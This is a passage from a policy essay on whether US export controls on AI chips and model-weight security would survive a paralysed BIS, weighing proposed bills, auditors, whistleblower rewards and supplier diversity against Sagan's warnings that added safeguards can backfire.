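Weight security would hold as well as before, but a theft would be more useful because the thief could more easily get hardware to run the weights. In an invented example, a thief has a 10% chance of copying the weights, and smuggling and renting hardware each have a 10% chance of working, independently. The thief then has about a 19% chance of getting hardware by at least one route, and about a 2% chance of getting both the weights and the hardware. If the paralysis raised the chance of smuggling hardware to 40% and of renting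 it to 80%, the chance of getting hardware would rise to 88%, and the chance of getting both would rise to nearly 9%.

Once BIS reopened, it could order data centres to stop serving Chinese customers, but it could not recover chips that had reached China or the models trained on them. Its licensing officers would also face a year's worth of applications, which in 2025 was about 30,500.

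## Would dividing the work among more agencies, firms and suppliers help?

If BIS stopped work for a year, other bodies could do only part of its job, because few have its powers. Congress could give them some of those powers. Other proposals would divide checking among auditors and whistleblowers, or spread supply across more companies and factories.

| Proposal | Shared cause it would weaken | Shared cause it would leave in place | Status in early December 2026 |
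|---|---|---|---|
| Let other departments force Entity List votes | Inaction at Commerce | A White House decision | House and Senate bills, referred to committee |
| Write limits on chip sales into statute | An official decision to allow the sales | Weak enforcement by BIS | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Protect BIS's funding | Shutdowns and budget cuts | A political decision | 2027 budget still unsettled |
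| Use outside auditors | Companies' interest in lax checks | Mistakes that auditors and companies share | Voluntary, and only for model behaviour |
| Reward whistleblowers | Dishonest managers | Inaction at BIS | The Senate passed a bill in May |
| Buy from more chip and security suppliers | A flaw in one company's products | Flaws that competitors share | Mostly left to buyers |
| Make chips outside Taiwan | A blockade of Taiwan | Dependence on TSMC | One Arizona factory in production |

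### Listing companies and limiting sales by statute

Bessent's complaint that Commerce "has the pen" is the best argument for a second body that can list companies. The Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act would let any member of the interagency committee demand a vote on listing a company. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, says the committee would normally have to vote within 30 days. BIS would then usually have to refuse licences for the listed company unless the members who voted to list it agreed to an exception, so Commerce could not undo a listing by licensing the sales.

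The House version went to committee in March 2026 and the Senate version in June, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8169* and PolicySoup's *S. 4840 (119th)*. Congress.wiki reports that another House bill would align BIS's lists with the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon could then, in effect, trigger export restrictions itself.

Neither bill would help much against the White House, because every department on the committee answers to the president. In February 2026, when BIS had added no one to the Entity List for four months, NTD's *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had added no one to its own list either. This is thin evidence, but it is what we would expect if the truce with China was restraining both departments.

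The AI Overwatch Act would transfer some decisions from the president to Congress. It is one of three measures that congressional leaders have agreed to include in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that the act aims to block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions to curb Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, which could reduce doubt about whether BIS has authority over rented computing power.

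The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, so officials could probably keep licensing it. They could also fail to enforce the ban, though ignoring a statute is legally riskier than shelving an agency's own rule. The January version of the bill would have let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Its sponsor compared the bill to the limits on foreign arms sales, a discouraging precedent because presidents can veto joint resolutions. In 2019 Trump vetoed three that would have stopped arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Congress failed to override him.

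The Match Act, another of the three measures, concerns chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose US controls on the allies' companies. If US policy later changed, controls that the Netherlands or Japan had adopted in their own law could survive, but those the US had imposed would not.

### Money, auditors and whistleblowers

Congress could protect BIS from shutdowns by funding it for several years at a time or letting it fund itself with fees. The Patent and Trademark Office, also part of the Commerce Department, has used its fee reserves to stay open during shutdowns. But the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, and a bureau that depended on exporters' fees might hesitate to upset those exporters.

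Investigators paid for with protected money can still be assigned to other work. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that Commerce moved BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, typically three or four at a time. The bureau has fewer than 200 special agents, so this diverted about 2% of them from investigations. Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited credible threats against Lutnick.

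Political decisions can affect a whole office. BIS has a unit that restricts risky foreign technology in American supply chains. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat* reports that the unit had announced no new rules for a year, though several investigations had progressed, and that senior officials had pressed its director to resign. A bigger budget would not have changed that, and the increase BIS wants for 2027 would not prevent a similar halt to chip enforcement.

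Outside auditors would be most useful at companies that profit from the customers they are supposed to check. They would help less if the auditor and the company used the same flawed method, such as a search of ownership records that misses front companies. BIS also has an auditor, the Commerce Department's inspector general, who opened an evaluation of the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November, according to RedState. The inspector general's office is separate from BIS, but the president can dismiss its head and removed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

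The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a $95 million penalty like the one Cadence paid, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million. Such sums could persuade a warehouse clerk to report a scheme that senior managers were hiding. The bill would also bar employers from punishing people who lawfully report violations.

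All these reports would go to BIS, which would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible one. That would add to the work of an overstretched bureau. And if BIS, for political reasons, stopped imposing fines, it would have no money to pay rewards.

### More suppliers and factories

Buying chips or security software from several companies protects against a flaw in one company's products, but it would not have protected against TEE.fail, which affected three competitors. *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which covers digital safety systems in nuclear plants, calls diversity the primary means of dealing with common-cause failures. It also warns that diversity makes systems more complex and may not deal with every source of systematic failure. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity, partly because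 of possible mistakes during maintenance. As with checks on customers, a second sign-in system from another supplier helps protect model weights only if a thief has to get past both.

Making chips outside Taiwan would reduce the damage from a blockade. In January 2026 the White House used its powers over imports to address dependence on foreign chips, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Production in Arizona would also help legally, because BIS has direct authority over American-made products and would not need its special rule for foreign-made chips to control them. But TSMC owns the factories in both Arizona and Taiwan, so a theft of its manufacturing secrets or a serious fault in its process could affect both.

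### Sagan's argument against adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that this could make the sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) describes three ways backups can backfire.

An added component can introduce a new common-mode error, a way for everything to fail at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes Sagan's example of an aircraft engine. An extra engine keeps the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it might also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines in this way. The table also assumes that each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

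| Engines | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% |

In Sagan's example, two engines are safer than one, but three are less safe than either one or two, because each added engine brings another chance of a failure that destroys the rest. The beta-factor model cannot produce this result, because it keeps the shared part of the risk constant as safeguards are added. Whatever the failure rate, a second engine helps only if fewer than half of engine failures destroy both engines.

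A guard can be this kind of component because he might work for the attackers. For AI, the closest parallel is model-weight security. If one audit firm could copy the weights of five developers, one dishonest auditor could steal from all five, even if they previously had no staff in common. There is no well-known case of an auditor or guard stealing weights, so the evidence comes from other industries. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This figure shows that guards sometimes steal, but it doesn't show that adding guards increases theft.

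People may shirk if they believe that others will do the job. Psychologists have found this among bystanders in emergencies, and Sagan thinks it also applies to guards because, unlike pumps, they know about one another. In the cloud control, a data centre, its chip supplier, its lender and the host government might each leave it to the others to find a tenant's real owner.

The evidence for shirking in AI controls is weak. According to Bessent, the departments that wanted to list Megaspeed were pressing Commerce to act rather than leaving the matter to it. The November rule also discourages suppliers from relying on others, because BIS presumes that a supplier knew about a forbidden use if the data centre gave it too little information.

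**Riskier behaviour.** Safety measures can encourage people to take more risks. Sagan says child poisonings rose after safety caps became compulsory on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber rings sealing a joint in its booster rocket. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the first ring. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold disabled both rings, and the shuttle was destroyed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead emphasises a culture in which engineers had gradually come to accept such risks.

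Chip controls could encourage the same behaviour if BIS approved sales to riskier buyers because the chips could report their location. A flaw in the location check would then affect chips that BIS might not have let out of the country without that check. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China combined looser licensing with new security conditions, but the conditions may not have made the administration any more willing to approve the sales, which it also wanted for other reasons.

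### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a good warning but no evidence of how large the problem was. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards together are then about 92% effective, and adding more reduces this only gradually. If each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 5% instead, a larger force soon becomes almost 100% effective.

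Bunn also described ways in which extra guards make one another more effective. A stronger force is more likely to fight, because guards who expect to lose may run away. A larger staff also lets managers require two people for every sensitive task. A traitor who could be disastrous among five guards should matter much less among twenty. But managers who hire in a hurry may shorten training and background checks, a risk BIS would face if it more than doubled its enforcement unit in a year.

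*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until the public feels safe. Security rose at first, but infiltrators made it fall before it reached the desired level. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltrators. Riskier behaviour did not cause a backfire by itself, though it left the system more vulnerable to one. The result depends on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows, so an agency that also hired more supervisors might avoid much of the problem.

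None of this shows how large the effects would be for AI controls. Sagan called his exchange with Bunn theoretical and said it made them realise they lacked good empirical work on insider threats, according to a transcript from CISAC (2017), a research centre at Stanford.

### The case for a single agency

In 2010 the Obama administration proposed to consolidate export controls. Defense Secretary Robert Gates called for a single control list, a single licensing agency, a single computer system and a single agency to coordinate enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Administration Unveils Proposal for Export Control Reform*. The licensing agency would have handled both the weapons that the State Department licensed and the dual-use goods that BIS licensed.

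Supporters expected a single agency to leave fewer gaps. Medill National Security Zone reported that the computer systems behind the two control lists were not connected. The White House said that the fragmented system, which had issued almost 130,000 licences in a year, weakened the government's ability to protect its most important technologies. The law firm Barnes Richardson reported that supporters also expected one agency to review applications faster and make consistent decisions. Export Law Blog's *One List to Rule Them All, One Agency to Find Them* (2010) pointed out that almost all US allies already worked this way, and predicted that the plan would fail in the Senate.

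Congress never created the single licensing agency. According to Boskage Trade News' *export reforms update* (2010), President Obama instead announced an Export Enforcement Coordination Center that would help the existing enforcement agencies work together without merging them.

AI chip licensing already resembles the 2010 plan, since BIS alone issues the licences, with mixed results. The rules for chips and rented computing power use one definition of an advanced chip, which spares companies from conflicting standards. But BIS's licensing delays show that a single agency can still be slow. Bringing the intelligence together also helps only if the people who have it act on it. The Associated Press cites an Axios report that Lutnick received a classified memo in spring 2026 about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected spy. Commerce listed Megaspeed in late November.

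Dividing work among agencies has greater drawbacks for some tasks than for others. If two agencies must approve a licence one after the other and each takes two months, the exporter waits four months. If either agency can add a company to a restricted list, having a second agency makes listing faster but creates more chances to list an innocent company. Two agencies with different definitions of an advanced chip would confuse exporters and create openings for smugglers. Each new agency that handles customer records or classified reports increases the number of people who could leak them.

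The powers to investigate and restrict are therefore the best ones to separate, while definitions should stay the same across agencies. Agencies could share leads without giving any one of them control over the others' cases. A shared database would still be a coupling factor, because one false ownership record could mislead every agency that relied on it.

### Testing independence before a failure

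Officials can look for hidden dependencies by rehearsing the loss of one part of the system. They might take twenty closed smuggling cases, remove every lead and document that came from BIS, and ask the FBI and customs to work with what is left. They could run a similar exercise without Nvidia's verification service and count how many location checks still work. They should record who had to ask the missing organisation for help and how long each substitute took.

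Nuclear sites already run tests in which mock attackers try to break in, using equipment similar to laser tag. Bunn says these tests have exposed weaknesses that operators then addressed. But the defenders know when a test is happening, so it may not reveal shirking. Bunn recommends that people independent of the guard force design tests of how its size affects performance, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. For the same reason, neither BIS nor Nvidia should design the exercise that removes its own role.

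A failed exercise is more informative than a successful one, because one failure is enough to reveal a link, while twenty successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. An exercise also cannot show how officials would respond to a real presidential order to stop enforcing a rule. Lawyers can work out which powers would survive the order, but not whether officials would be willing to use them.

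Reviews of real incidents avoid the artificiality of an exercise. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site. A new detection system had increased false alarms tenfold, and the cameras that guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. The guards' response to an alarm at any of the fences depended on the same cameras, so the fences were not three independent barriers.

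Rausand and Lundteigen report that the nuclear industry has exchanged data on common-cause failures internationally since 1994. Bunn and Sagan found in 2014 that organisations routinely shared lessons from safety incidents but had nothing comparable for nuclear security. AI developers and cloud companies could report break-ins and false customer records to a body that looks for shared causes. At BIS, the inspector general could check whether smuggling cases were delayed while the agents working on them were guarding Lutnick. Such reviews would miss failures that nobody noticed or reported, including the most successful thefts.

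Governments could also publish a list of what each control depends on, like the tables reliability engineers use to record the features that components share. Outsiders could then spot shared dependencies without waiting for an incident.

Such a list can only include links its compilers thought to look for. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems the pilots used to steer. Each system had its own fluid and pumps, and the pumps had different power sources. A list of those parts would have shown three independent systems unless it also recorded where the pipes ran. A list of AI dependencies could also help an attacker choose a target, so the public version might name agencies and suppliers but leave out which employees hold which keys.
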